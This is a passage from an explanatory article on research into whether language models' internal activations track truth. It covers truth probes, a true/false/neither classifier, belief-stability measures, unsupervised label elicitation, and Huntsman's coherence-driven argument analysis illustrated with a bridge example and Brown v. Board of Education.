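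They also found that a standard statistical method with no consistency condition gave much the same results as Burns's method. The condition therefore seems to have contributed little, and the search found whatever feature was most prominent. Adding further rules of logic might exclude bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice. Representing what different people believe is useful for a model trained on people's writing, and a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the facts.

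### True, false or neither

A model may also have no information about a statement. Because p and q must add up to 1, support still has to go to one side or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third category, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Their trilemma, the choice between true, false and neither, is unrelated to the Münchhausen trilemma. They tested 16 models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

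They criticise three assumptions behind earlier probes:

- *Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale.* A probe built on this assumption has nowhere to put Staakess.
- *People's labels describe what the model has learned.* A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may never have come across Bissau.
- *The signal sits at the end of the sentence.* It may be strongest at the word that makes the sentence true or false.

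Probes with only two categories often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", then combined them. Their probe did best overall, including on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The directions in the activations that indicated truth and falsehood weren't opposites. Pushing a model's activations in the "true" direction affected the probability of the correct next word differently from the probability of a random word, so the model seems to use the signal. The tests covered only fairly small models and simple English sentences that relate two things.

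"Neither" means here that the model lacks support for treating a statement as true or as false. A statement about a real village's location is still true or false even if the village never appeared in the model's training text. The probe doesn't rely on coherence alone, because people supplied the labels from databases of places, medicines and words. Anyone who doubts the probe's verdicts therefore has to ask whether those databases are accurate.

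Using probes doesn't make models' errors independent either. When Gorbett and colleagues used trained probes in place of the models' answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. This was because the probes were more accurate; their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the answers. Pairing models from different families, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly.

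### Does a stable belief deserve trust?

Some of a model's verdicts fit with the rest better than others do. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. This makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway more fragile than its belief about Paris.

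To measure this, they take a statement that the model's activations mark as true and pair it with every other statement the model doesn't reject. For each pair, a probe reads the activations for a sentence of the form "Given [the other statement], [the original statement]" and estimates the probability that the original is true. The belief's *stability* is the share of pairs in which this probability stays above a threshold. Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

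Dies and colleagues then matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but most of the differences were small and uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

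Stability may therefore help to identify which answers a model will change under pressure, but not which answers are true. The researchers point out that a mistaken judgement would be very stable if no counterevidence could change it, and that a model ought to change its answer when someone gives it a good reason.

### Training on labels that fit together

A coherence test can work surprisingly well if the model already has the right concept. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models on "true" and "false" labels that the models had generated themselves. The procedure starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given all the others, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled "true". It keeps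 changes that make the labels easier to predict from one another, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| | Burns's method | Training on labels that fit together | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
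| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better in chat and safety but worse in mathematics and programming.

Wen and colleagues answer Farquhar's criticism by requiring labels to predict one another as well as to be consistent. This excludes the even-numbered questions, unless word-counting happens to be a natural way for a model to judge answers. But the method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected the sun with good poetry. They say people still need to check whether a model has interpreted its task as intended.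 They also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the training data for Llama, the model they used for the main tests, though the data for their own assistant was new.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. When many sets of labels are possible, the method favours the set that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. This works to the extent that the model's probabilities are a good guide. They come from its training text, so the specified set is, in effect, much of what people have written. Coherence with that text is much stronger evidence of truth than coherence with a novel, because many of the writers had observed what they described. It offers less protection against a mistake that nearly all of them made.

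### Fixing some propositions in advance

In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) proposes giving certain propositions a privileged place from the start. A language model first rates how well each related pair of propositions fits together, from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect fit. It is told to ignore whether either proposition is true. An ordinary algorithm then divides the propositions into two groups. It scores the division by adding up the ratings of all the separated pairs and reversing the sign, so separating propositions that conflict raises the score and separating propositions that fit lowers it.

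Take three propositions:

- A: The bridge is 312 metres long.
- B: The engineer's final drawings give its length as 312 metres.
- C: The bridge is 309 metres long.

Suppose the pair A and B is rated 1, and C is rated −1 with each of them. Putting A and B in one group and C in the other separates the two conflicting pairs and scores −(−1 − 1) = 2. Grouping A with C and leaving B alone scores −(1 − 1) = 0. The first division is the best one, but the score doesn't show which group to accept, because accepting C and rejecting A and B would also score 2.

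Huntsman breaks the tie by treating propositions that people have already established as accepted. If somebody has looked at the drawings, B is accepted, and so A is too. Huntsman applied the method to the arguments in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. Experiments with dolls had supported the claim that segregation harmed Black children. The group containing that claim also included three statements by the lawyer defending segregation, one of which admitted that segregation was harmful.

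Huntsman suggests that fixing established propositions can anchor a coherence theory of truth in a correspondence theory. More accurately, fixing them improves a *test* of truth. The drawings are evidence of the bridge's length because an engineer worked out that length, and the calculation only transfers that evidence from B to A. A modest foundationalist could describe the method this way too, with the fixed propositions as points where justification stops, though people can reconsider them.

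The method can find conflicts that a reader might miss in a long argument, but its results depend on which claims people fix as true. Huntsman accepts that someone might fix falsehoods as true, and replies that lies can't last when they are easy to expose. Honest mistakes can be harder to expose. If the surveyor fixed C as true because she trusted her faulty tape, the same calculation would reject the engineer's correct drawings.
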